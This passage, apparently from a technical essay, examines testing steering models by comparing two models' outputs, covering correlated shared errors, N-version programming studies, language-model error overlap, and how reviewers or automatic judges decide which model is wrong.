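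Tian and colleagues took their tolerance from the model's usual error. They shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred images, changed the brightness and contrast, and added artificial rain and fog. If $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for image $i$ and $\theta_{ti}$ the model's output after alteration $t$, the model passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

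where $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is its mean squared error on unaltered images. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer false alarms and misses more errors. The formula uses the driver's angle, so in its final form DeepTest isn't purely a comparison of a model with itself. It assumes that a good answer for the original photograph is still good after the alteration.

Tian and colleagues report thousands of errors found this way. They cite the mean squared error, which was 0.41 on the flagged images and 0.035 on the originals, as evidence that the errors are real. But the formula flags images because their squared error is large, so their average was bound to be high. The comparison does show roughly how large the errors were. The contest data scaled angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees at the road wheels, and if these figures use the same scale, typical errors rose from about 5 degrees to 16.

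Some of the alterations do change the right answer. When an image shifts sideways, the car appears to be out of position, and Bojarski and colleagues used exactly such images to teach DAVE-2 to steer back towards the lane. A network with that training should respond to the shift, and DeepTest could count the response as a mistake. To avoid this, Tian and colleagues reported errors only for alterations under which the model's average error stayed close to normal:

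$$\left|\text{MSE}_{\text{altered}}-\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}\right|\le\epsilon.$$

The filter removes large rotations, as intended, but it would also remove fog if fog made the model steer badly on most images, because the average error would then be far from normal. The filter works best for alterations that a model usually handles but occasionally fails on.

### Images that a camera could record

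A disagreement between models on an altered image matters less if no car will encounter anything like that image. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their three kinds of change don't capture all real distortions, and give shadows from other objects as an unsolved case. Gao and Han added sun glare, fog, rain and drops on the windscreen to driving images, using the gradient to decide where the effect should be strongest. They concluded that altered images were often unrealistic and had little chance of appearing on a real road. Their gradient method may have contributed to this, because where real fog is thickest doesn't depend on its effect on a neural network.

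*DeepBillboard* (2020) makes the same criticism of tests that change pixels, and changes the physical scene instead. It generates a printable roadside billboard designed to disturb the steering of passing cars. The image has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and the search maximises both the size and the duration of the steering error. DeepXplore tests single photographs, and a difference on one frame may disappear on the next. Cars will encounter a DeepBillboard image only if an attacker puts it up, so the method provides more evidence about security than about everyday driving.

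Another approach is to search over a description of the scene, which *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) applies to handwritten digits and to steering. For a road, the description could be a list of points along the centre line. The search moves the points and rejects any road that breaks rules such as a minimum bend radius, and software draws what the camera would see. Every image then shows a road that could exist, though the image may look like a computer game. The description also includes the position of the lane, so a program can check each model against it without relying on disagreement.

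Generative models could produce images that also look real. Gao and Han tried CycleGAN, which learns to convert images from one collection to the style of another without matching pairs. One network generates converted images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and a reverse conversion has to recover the original. Gao and Han used it to make simulator images look like real driving footage and vice versa, and it changed skies, trees and lighting convincingly. They suggest turning daytime recordings into night scenes, on which a model should steer as before. This only works if the lane markings stay exactly where they were, which a realistic appearance doesn't guarantee.

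Generators also solve a technical problem for DeepXplore's kind of search. There is no simple way to calculate how "more snow" changes each pixel, so the search has no gradient to follow. If a generator $g$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image, the search can change $z$ instead of the pixels and look for

$$\max_z\left|f_1(g(z))-f_2(g(z))\right|,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two driving models. Each image is then one that the generator can produce, which rules out most meaningless noise. But the search favours whatever separates the models, and that includes the generator's own mistakes, such as a lane line that splits in two for no reason.

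Better image quality doesn't remove this difficulty. A generator trained mostly on common scenes may draw rare ones badly, which would fit the low rating that Reis and colleagues give AI-generated data. One possible check is to run both driving models on real frames that resemble a generated image. Researchers could find these frames by searching recorded footage, much as Pei and colleagues searched for mislabelled digits. If the models disagree on the real frames too, the disagreement isn't just a product of the generator.

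## Mistakes that both models share

A search for disagreement cannot find scenes where both models make the same steering mistake. This limit applies to both stored footage and altered photographs, so the method's value depends on how often two models make the same mistake.

### The error that the gap leaves out

Suppose the correct steering angle for a frame is $y$, one model outputs $a$ and the other $b$. Write $m=(a+b)/2$ for the average of the two outputs. Each output lies half the gap away from $m$, on opposite sides, so if we square the two errors and average them, the cross terms cancel:

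$$\frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}=(m-y)^2+\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

A program can calculate the last term from the two outputs alone. The term $(m-y)^2$ requires the correct angle, which nobody has for unlabelled footage. Here are four cases in which the correct angle is zero:

| $a$ | $b$ | Average squared error | $(m-y)^2$, invisible | $(a-b)^2/4$, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | −5° | 25 | 0 | 25 |
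| 10° | 0° | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 15° | 5° | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| 5° | 5° | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same gap, although the errors are very different. In the last row, both models steer five degrees too far to the same side, and every score based on the gap stays at zero while this continues. If these are steering-wheel angles, the car from the earlier example would be about 3.6 metres off course, roughly a lane's width, after two seconds at 108 km/h.

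Over many frames, the size of the invisible part depends on how closely the errors of the two models follow each other. Suppose both errors average zero and have the same typical size, and let $\rho$ be their correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The visible term then makes up a share

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the average squared error. For unrelated errors this is a half, which isn't as bad as it sounds. If one model is wrong by ten degrees and the other is right, the formula puts half the error in each term, but the gap is the full ten degrees and a program will flag it. The real trouble starts at high correlations. At $\rho=0.8$ only a tenth of the squared error is visible.

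### Counting every kind of mistake on ImageNet

No one can calculate this breakdown for the MIT driving data, because the correct steering angles are missing. It can be calculated for the 50,000 labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection on which Fridman and colleagues also tested their method. The primary classifier, ResNet-50, got 25.2% of them wrong on its first guess, and the secondary, VGG-16, got 29.0% wrong. Their first guesses differed on 23.3%. The group assumed that a person would label every disputed photograph correctly, which still left 10.7% of the answers wrong.

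We can sort all the photographs from these four numbers:

1. The person corrects every disputed photograph, so the remaining 10.7% must be those on which both networks gave the same wrong answer.
2. The networks agreed on 76.7% of photographs. Taking away the 10.7% leaves 66.0% on which both were right.
3. ResNet-50 was wrong on 25.2%, so 14.5% of all photographs were disputed ones that it got wrong. For VGG-16 the figure is 18.3%.
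4. Together these make 32.8%, but only 23.3% were disputed. The extra 9.5% must be photographs that we counted twice, because both networks were wrong and gave different answers.

| Outcome | Share of photographs | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | No |
| Only ResNet-50 wrong | 5.0% | Yes |
| Only VGG-16 wrong | 8.8% | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | 9.5% | Yes |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10.7% | No |

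Disagreement is a good way to choose which photographs to check. If the person had checked the same number at random, 19.3% of the answers would still have been wrong. But the person never checked about 5,350 of the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, which made up 42% of its mistakes.

The split doesn't really support Fridman and colleagues' conclusion that the two networks "do not fail the same way". VGG-16 was also wrong on 80% of the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, whereas unrelated errors would give 29%. When both were wrong, they chose the same one of the 999 wrong categories 53% of the time. However, random choice is an unfair comparison, because some categories look alike. Some shared "mistakes" may also be reasonable answers, because a label may be wrong or a photograph may show several objects.

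The claim in the paper's abstract that disagreement is sufficient to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy with human help is also too strong. The person has already checked every photograph on which the two networks' first guesses differ, so reducing the error below 10.7% would require checking photographs on which they agree.

Cases where both models are wrong are a bigger problem for voting than for having a person check disagreements. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, study systems that combine several object detectors for a simulated car, using different models or different cameras. They point out that no voting rule can recover an error common to every detector. On ImageNet, a rule that picks one of the two models' first guesses could be right on at most 79.8% of photographs, because both guesses are wrong on the other 20.2%. A person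 who checks the disagreements can reach 89.3%, since two different wrong answers still produce a flag.

Two wrong steering models can differ in fewer ways than two wrong classifiers, because a classifier can be wrong in hundreds of ways, while a car in a lane can mostly be wrong only to the left or to the right. If two models fail on the same frame, and each is equally likely to err to either side independently of the other, they will err to the same side half the time. Some of these same-side errors will still differ enough in size for the disagreement to reach a threshold.

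### What "independently trained" can mean

Fridman and colleagues describe the secondary system as "independently trained to perform the same task". Yet ResNet-50 and VGG-16 learned from the same photographs and labels, and the MIT driving network learned to copy Autopilot's steering. Independence can refer to at least five different things:

| What differs | Mistakes this may separate | Mistakes both may still make |
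|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Accidents of a single training run | Anything the shared data teaches |
| Network design | Failures caused by one design, such as seeing only one frame | Errors in shared recordings or labels |
| Recordings | Trouble with snow, if only one set lacks it | Trouble with conditions missing from both sets |
| Source of the steering labels | Habits of one group of drivers, such as cutting bends | Failures on scenes missing from both sets of recordings |
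| Maker | Possibly all of the above | Errors from shared suppliers, data or methods |

Using different starting weights is the easiest change and probably the least useful, because both networks still learn from the same data. Different recordings and labels should help more with mistakes that come from the data. But even if two models differ in everything on the list, their images still come from the same road, and low sun may hide a lane marking from both. A second camera can help if dirt or glare affects only one camera, but not if the marking has worn away.

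Different brand names are weak evidence that two driving models are independent. Fridman and colleagues report that more than 15 million vehicles have technology from Mobileye, which supplied the first version of Autopilot, so cars from two brands could use the same software to detect lane lines. Different versions of one product, such as openpilot, share even more.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore can't find a mistake that all its networks make. They think this isn't a significant problem in practice because developers build and train most networks independently, making a shared mistake unlikely, but they don't report how often it happens. Their own three driving networks, all variants of DAVE-2, learned from the same Udacity recordings. *Model Fusion* (Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues, 2018) also combines three "independently designed" steering networks that are all based on Udacity's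 data. If the drivers in those recordings cut a certain kind of bend, all of these networks could have learned to cut it too.

### Programs written by people who never spoke

Software engineers had made the same assumption long before. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among their programs' outputs is supposed to hide any one team's mistakes. The slat and flap system of the Airbus A310 used two programs in a way that closely resembles steering disagreement. The system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for a set time. Some engineers also proposed testing two programs on huge numbers of inputs and assuming that their output was correct whenever they agreed.

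*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

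The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of program $i$, independence would make the probability of two or more failures on one test

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j),$$

where the product is the probability that no program fails and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, this gives about 127 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

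Pairs of programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California failed all of those and 936 in total. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect such a line from the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation also holds for driving, two well-tested models could have fewer errors than two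 poor ones but share a larger fraction of them.

The tenfold excess doesn't directly measure how many errors a comparison would miss. Each test produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a program failed if any of them was wrong, so two programs could fail the same test and still disagree. The study also covered only one small programming task.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and correct code. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

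Changing the agent or language helped surprisingly little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agents and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are nearly in line, the circle through them can be enormous even though a small one would contain them.

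Ron and colleagues still found that combining programs helped. A majority vote of three programs lowered the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Shared faults probably explain the 419 failures that remained in the worst case. A vote fails whenever two of its three programs fail, and within each of the three programming languages, 419 tests caused two or more programs to fail together.

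### Correlated errors between AI models

Recent measurements on language models are more direct, because they count identical wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

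On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company and sharing a basic architecture each raised agreement by about seven or eight percentage points. Pairs with neither in common still agreed far more often than chance would predict. Some connections were impossible to guess from the models' names. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

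Part of this overlap comes from questions with one very tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They take all cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measure the share $O$ in which both give the same wrong answer. They then estimate the share $E$ that chance would produce, from the two error rates and from how often other models choose the same wrong answer to that question. The corrected score is

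$$\kappa=\frac{O-E}{1-E}.$$

For the two ImageNet classifiers, $O$ is 10.7 divided by 34.0, or 31.5%. Even if the classifiers always chose the same category when both were wrong, $E$ would be only 15.6%, so $\kappa$ is at least 0.19, and a tendency to choose the same wrong categories can't explain the whole overlap.

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict whether two models will fail differently. They compressed the models' answers to open-ended questions together to measure how much structure the answers shared. By this measure, the average $\kappa$ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones. When they grouped pairs by how much the answers differed in meaning, the averages at the two ends were nearly equal, at 0.141 and 0.139. It would therefore be risky to choose a secondary driving model just because its steering looks different on ordinary roads.

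The closest parallel to a steering angle is a numerical forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Under the assumptions used earlier, two driving models with the same correlation would have only about 11% of their squared error in the visible term.

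Comparing more models can expose more mistakes even when a majority vote among them is less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. If the best model was one of the 15, then some other model had the right answer for about five in six of its mistakes, and comparing it with all the others would have flagged those mistakes. But any mistake by the weakest model would also produce a flag when the best model was right.

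Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which differences matter. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, and then let groups of five programs vote. The table gives the improvement as a share of what independent failures would have allowed:

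| What the five programs had in common | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 42% |
| Different styles | 44% |

Using different models helped most, but even then the groups achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

The study also reports that failures overlap more on difficult inputs, but much of the reported rise comes from the number of tests. A real rise would be a problem for a method meant to find edge cases. The study's overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. This score equals the usual correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by $\sqrt{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. If each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases,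 dividing by that factor gives correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

It is also unclear whether better models share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when different companies made them. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests. The two studies measure different things. Errors in an answer key could also exaggerate the first result, because two good models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing a mistake wherever the key was wrong.

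These measurements suggest that DeepXplore's assumption is too optimistic, but none of them involves steering. Driving models might share more errors than language models because their input is much less varied, or fewer because companies that record their own fleets may share less training data. The correlation between the errors of two commercial driving models could be well above or below 0.77.

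### How different the second model should be

Pei and colleagues ran a small test of what happens when the models are too alike. They trained a simple network, LeNet-1, to read handwritten digits, then trained variants that differed slightly from it. For each variant, they counted the steps DeepXplore needed to make the two networks disagree, averaged over 100 starting images, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image.

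| Difference from the original network | Average steps to a disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | None found |
| 1 training image | None found |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 5 passes through the training data | 454 |
| 40 passes | 210 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |

A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. After one filter was added or removed, the search produced a disagreement between the networks faster than it did after 10,000 of the 60,000 training images were changed. This doesn't show that design matters more than data, because a network with a different number of filters needs a different set of starting weights, so the filter comparison probably changed both the design and the starting weights. The extra training images also came from the same collection, which is very different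 from using another company's recordings. The trial measures how easily a search can produce a disagreement, which may have little to do with how often the networks make the same mistake on unaltered images.

Making the secondary system different is easy if it can also be bad. Suppose the primary system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 moments, two correct models always agree, and two models that are both wrong always make the same mistake:

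| Secondary system | Its own mistakes | Shared mistakes | Primary's mistakes found | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 20 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Equally good but different | 20 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Much weaker | 200 | 8 | 12 | 204 |

The near copy raises very few flags for a reviewer to check and finds almost none of the primary's mistakes. The much weaker model finds as many of the primary's mistakes as the equally good one, but 94% of its flags come from its own mistakes. Raising the threshold would remove some of those flags, but it would also miss any of the primary's mistakes that produce only a small gap. The weak model might find fewer than 12 of the primary's mistakes, because a poor model often fails on the same scenes as a good one, as happened with images on ImageNet.

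The MIT driving experiment had some of both problems, because its secondary network was much weaker than Autopilot and had learned from it. An equally good model from another company would work better as the secondary network, but one is expensive to build and companies seldom lend theirs to competitors.

A developer can at least measure the overlap before choosing a second model. The developer collects a few hundred moments in which people have confirmed that the primary system steered wrongly, runs each candidate on them, and counts how often it makes nearly the same error. If a candidate does so in 60 of 100 cases, comparing the two models will miss about 60% of similar failures. But the sample contains only failures that somebody noticed. If they were found through earlier disagreements with another model, the sample will leave out the mistakes that models tend to share, and the candidate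 will look more independent than it is.

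## Which of the two models is wrong

Even with a well-chosen second model, a reviewer who opens a flagged clip has two steering angles and no label. A large enough gap between the angles proves that at least one model is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. On many roads, even a fairly large gap doesn't prove that either model is wrong.

### What the gap alone proves

Suppose there is a single correct angle $y$. The models output $a$ and $b$, and the gap between them is $d=|a-b|$. The two errors together must be at least as large as the gap:

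$$|a-y|+|b-y|\ge d.$$

When the two models' steering angles differ by $d$, at least one model is off by $d/2$ or more. If the outputs are 0 and 6 degrees, at least one error is 3 degrees or larger. When the correct angle is 3 degrees, both models are off by 3. When it is 0, one model is correct and the other is off by 6, and when it is −2, the errors are 2 and 8. Swapping the two models leaves the bound unchanged, so it can't show which model is wrong.

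Most roads don't have a single correct steering angle. If every angle in a range of width $w$ is acceptable, two good models can differ by as much as $w$. Only a gap $d$ larger than $w$ proves that a model is wrong, and at least one model must then be outside the range by $(d-w)/2$ or more. For example, if the acceptable range is 4 degrees wide and the models differ by 6 degrees, at least one is outside the range by 1 degree or more. A gap of 3 degrees doesn't show whether either model is wrong, since both could be within the range or both could be far outside it on the same side.

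We can estimate $w$ for a simple case. A car 1.9 metres wide, in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. For the car from the earlier examples, one degree of error at the steering wheel moves the car sideways by 0.18 metres in one second at 108 km/h, and by four times as much in two seconds. If staying between the lines is the only requirement, the acceptable range is:

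| Speed | Time the angle is held | Acceptable error to either side | Width $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h | 1 s | 4.4° | 8.9° |
| 108 km/h | 2 s | 1.1° | 2.2° |
| 36 km/h | 2 s | 10° | 20° |

By this standard, a steady gap of 6 degrees on a motorway proves a fault if it lasts two seconds, but not if it lasts only one. At town speed, even a gap of 15 degrees for two seconds does not prove a fault, although one of the models may still be steering towards a parked car.

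### Two right answers

The acceptable steering angles may fall into separate ranges. For example, if a mattress lies in the middle of a wide, empty road, the acceptable angles might be 8 to 12 degrees to the left or right. Two models that steer 10 degrees in opposite directions would then differ by 20 degrees and both be right, while two that output 0 and 1 degree would nearly agree and both hit the mattress. In this case, the size of the disagreement alone proves that at least one model is wrong only if it exceeds 24 degrees, the distance between the two outermost acceptable angles.

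Driving models also differ in how far they plan to travel. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran six recent models on recorded street scenes from Boston and Singapore with a pedestrian nearby. They compared how far each model planned to travel in 2.5 seconds with how far the human driver travelled. They also set the car's speed to 8 metres per second in the input and counted how many plans would hit the pedestrian.

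| Driving model | Planned distance (human driver = 1) | Plans that would hit the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% |

The planned distances differ by up to a factor of four. Some of this difference is probably driving style, since a model that plans to creep past a pedestrian and one that plans to pass at a normal speed may both be driving acceptably. But style doesn't explain all of it. SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, so its long plans may be a reaction to unfamiliar real images. AutoVLA had collisions even though its planned distances were close to the human's, so matching the human's distance did not guarantee safety.

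Differences in distance travelled can look like differences in steering. Suppose two models plan to follow the same bend, which has a radius of 100 metres, one at 10 metres per second and the other at 5. After 2.5 seconds, the faster plan has moved 3.1 metres to the side of the original direction and the slower one 0.8 metres. The sideways gap between them is 2.3 metres, although both plans trace the same curve. Comparing the paths at equal distances along the road, instead of at equal times, removes this false disagreement.

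One way to separate style from error is to change something in the image that shouldn't matter. When Yang and colleagues at Wisconsin made the images look like night, DiffusionDrive planned to go 37% faster, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF 12% faster. A tendency toward short or long plans can't explain that. If one of two disagreeing models changes its steering a lot when the picture gets slightly darker and the other doesn't, the unstable one is more likely to be wrong. This is only a clue, because a model that uses little of the scene will also be stable.

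### Blame from past errors

A developer who knows how accurate each model has been can make a better guess. Suppose that both models' errors average zero, follow a normal distribution and are independent, with typical sizes (standard deviations) $s_A$ and $s_B$. Given a gap of $d$, model A's expected share of it is

$$d\,\frac{s_A^2}{s_A^2+s_B^2},$$

and the rest belongs to model B. With spreads of 1 and 3 degrees and a gap of 6, A's share is 0.6 degrees and B's is 5.4. B's typical error is only three times as large as A's, but the formula uses squares, so B gets nine times as much of the blame.

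Under the same assumptions, the probability that A made the larger error is about 0.6% for a gap of 6 degrees and 34% for a gap of 1 degree. Track records are therefore most decisive for the large gaps that a flagging rule selects, provided the assumptions still hold there.

Independence is the easiest assumption to doubt, since models often share errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' errors, A's expected share becomes

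$$d\,\frac{s_A^2-\rho s_As_B}{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho s_As_B}.$$

With the same spreads and a correlation of 0.5, A's share of the 6-degree gap is −0.4 degrees and B's is 6.4. The minus sign means that both models are off to the same side, so the correct angle lies outside the range between their outputs.

Rare scenes cause a bigger problem, because $s_A$ and $s_B$ come mostly from ordinary driving. If A's typical error rises to 6 degrees on snow while B's stays at 3, A's expected share of the gap is 4.8 degrees and B's is 1.2. A developer who used the ordinary figures would have wrongly blamed B with great confidence.

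*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) reports simulator results for SimLingo and another model, TF++. On ordinary scenes the two performed almost equally, with success rates of 79.3% for SimLingo and 78.5% for TF++. On unfamiliar versions of those scenes, SimLingo's rate fell to 55.0% and TF++'s to 61.1%, a difference that the ordinary results did not indicate. TF++ also uses a laser scanner, which may have helped.

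The rankings in *Beyond the Leaderboard* changed more. A rule-based driving score over 783 scenes in Singapore ranked AutoVLA first and DiffusionDriveV2 third. On the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, they ranked fifth and last. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.09, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six models.

A developer could keep a separate record of each model's errors for each condition, but only for conditions that occur often enough. To estimate a model's typical error on snow to within about 10%, the developer needs known correct steering angles from roughly 50 separate snowy situations. The developer can collect that many for snow, but won't have 50 recordings of a mattress on a motorway.

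### A third model

If two models disagree, a third can break the tie. Pei and colleagues used a majority vote to label the images that DeepXplore generated, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right. They tested this on handwritten digits by adding 100 generated images to the training data of three networks. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of random images or adversarial ones (images changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network fail). Most of the labels were therefore probably usable, but they don't report how many were correct, and they didn't repeat the test for steering.

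Suppose we add a third model and take the majority choice. Assume that each model's choice is either right or wrong, that the models' errors are independent, and that each is wrong with probability $p$ in this kind of scene. When A and B disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the third model agrees with the right one with probability $1-p$. The majority is therefore no more reliable than the third model alone. If each model is wrong in 5% of ordinary scenes, the majority is right in 95% of the disagreements there, but if each is wrong in 60% of cases at a certain kind of roadworks, the majority is right in only 40%.

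Shared training data makes a majority vote even less reliable. If two of Pei and colleagues' three driving networks learned the same mistake from the Udacity recordings, they would outvote the one that got the scene right.

The natural way for three models to vote on a steering angle is to take the middle value. If two of the outputs are within 1 degree of a single correct angle, the middle value must be too, however far off the third is. This guarantee fails for the mattress because the car can steer around either side, so there is no single correct angle. If the outputs are 10 degrees left, 10 degrees right and 0, the middle value is 0, the only one of the three that would make the car hit the mattress.

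Running a third model on stored footage costs only computing time, but a suitable one is as hard to obtain as the second.

### Human review

In their test on photographs, Fridman and colleagues assumed that the person who settled a disagreement was always right. That simplification is reasonable for naming objects, but less so for driving.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgements on deliberately difficult cases. In each case a reviewer compared the path a human driver had taken with an alternative from a stock of possible paths for the same scene. One of the researchers, with more than five years' experience in the field, judged all 1,166 pairs in the test set. In 663 pairs the choice was between staying in the lane and making progress, and the reviewer preferred the human driver's path in 91.7% of them. In the other 503 the alternative simply got further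 along the road, and the reviewer preferred the human's path in only 60.4%.

These figures depend on one person's judgement, and nobody measured how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The group also discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. That makes sense for a study of evaluation methods, but a reviewer of flagged clips can't discard the hard ones, and two models are more likely to disagree in those scenes.

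Asking reviewers which of two paths is better makes them pick one even if both are good or both are dangerous. Scoring each path separately, as Waymo's raters did, avoids this. Xu and colleagues report that scores for the second-best and third-best paths varied widely, and that many of the third-best fell below the minimum for a safe path. So a path that differs from the best one may be acceptable or dangerous, and a comparison alone doesn't show which.

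Review is also slow. At the error rates of the MIT experiment, an hour of Autopilot driving would produce about 421 flagged seconds. If these came in five-second runs and each run took a minute to judge, reviewing that hour would take about 84 minutes.

### Substitutes for a reviewer

Human review is slow, so several groups have looked for an automatic way to choose between two paths. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 862 of the DriveCritic pairs, after removing more unclear cases. The methods included GPT-5, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2025, with no extra training for the task, and two models trained to assess driving, Song and colleagues' DriveCritic and NVIDIA's DriveJudge.

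| Method of choosing | Agreement with the human preference |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Fixed driving rules | 56.5% |
| Closeness to the human driver's path | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | 82.8% |

Song and colleagues chose these pairs because they expected fixed rules to misjudge them, so rules would do better on ordinary disagreements. On the original 1,166 pairs, the rules agreed with the reviewer only 41.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss.

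If a person was driving, the recording includes their steering, which can serve as the correct answer without extra work. In the DriveCritic pairs, one of the two paths is the human's, so "closeness to the human" always selects that path. The 70.5% is therefore the share of pairs in which the reviewer preferred what the driver did. A developer who treats the driver as correct would be wrong in about three in ten of these pairs.

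Drivers also make outright mistakes. Sun and colleagues searched a large set of NVIDIA recordings for human driving that scored badly on the rules. Annotators judged 33,577 two-second windows and classed 15.3% of them as driving failures. Because this is a selected sample, the figure doesn't measure how often people drive badly in general, but anyone who uses disagreements to find difficult scenes will also have a selected sample.

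Autopilot was steering for most of the MIT recordings, so the driver's own steering was usually not available to show which model was wrong. Using the recorded angle to decide in those periods would have meant treating Autopilot as right every time.

**Rules and maps.** A program can check whether each path leaves the road, hits something or strays from its lane. The fixed rules in the table are EPDMS, a widely used set. EPDMS multiplies the results of the strictest checks, such as collisions and driving off the road, so failing one can reduce the whole score to zero. It then multiplies the product by a weighted average of softer measures, including lane keeping, progress and comfort. A path scores zero for lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds.

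The softer measures cause most of the problems. Suppose a van blocks part of the lane and the score is a plain average of safety, progress and lane keeping. Driving around the van scores 1 for safety, 1 for progress and 0 for lane keeping, an average of 0.67. Waiting behind it scores 1, 0.4 and 1, an average of 0.8. Waiting therefore scores higher, although most drivers would go around. This also explains why annotators found nothing unreasonable in about 85% of the human driving that Sun and colleagues had selected for its low rule scores.

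DriveJudge first uses a model that reads images and text to decide which rules apply to the scene, and then ordinary code calculates them. Its score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m},$$

where $s_m$ is the result for rule $m$, $w_m$ is the rule's weight and $g_m$ is how relevant the model considers it. If the model sets the relevance of lane keeping to zero for the blocked lane, the path around the van scores 1 and the path that waits scores 0.7. This is the best automatic method in the table, but it still disagrees with the human preference in about one case in six. Learned judges can be erratic as well. DriveCritic gave a different answer for 18.2% of the pairs when Song and colleagues merely swapped the order of the two paths.

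The strict rules (avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction) are more reliable than lane keeping for deciding which model is wrong. Song and colleagues found that human drivers in their source data scored 1.00, after rounding, on all three strict rules, but only 0.87 on lane keeping in the test portion. Good drivers almost never break the strict rules, so if only one model's path runs off the road, that model is very probably wrong. Checking these rules requires a map and the positions of nearby objects, which ordinary dashcam video doesn't include.

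### Replaying the moment

A developer can also rebuild the scene in a simulator, let each model steer in turn, and see what happens. Unlike a vote, this can show that both models are right, for instance when they safely pass the mattress on different sides, or that both are wrong.

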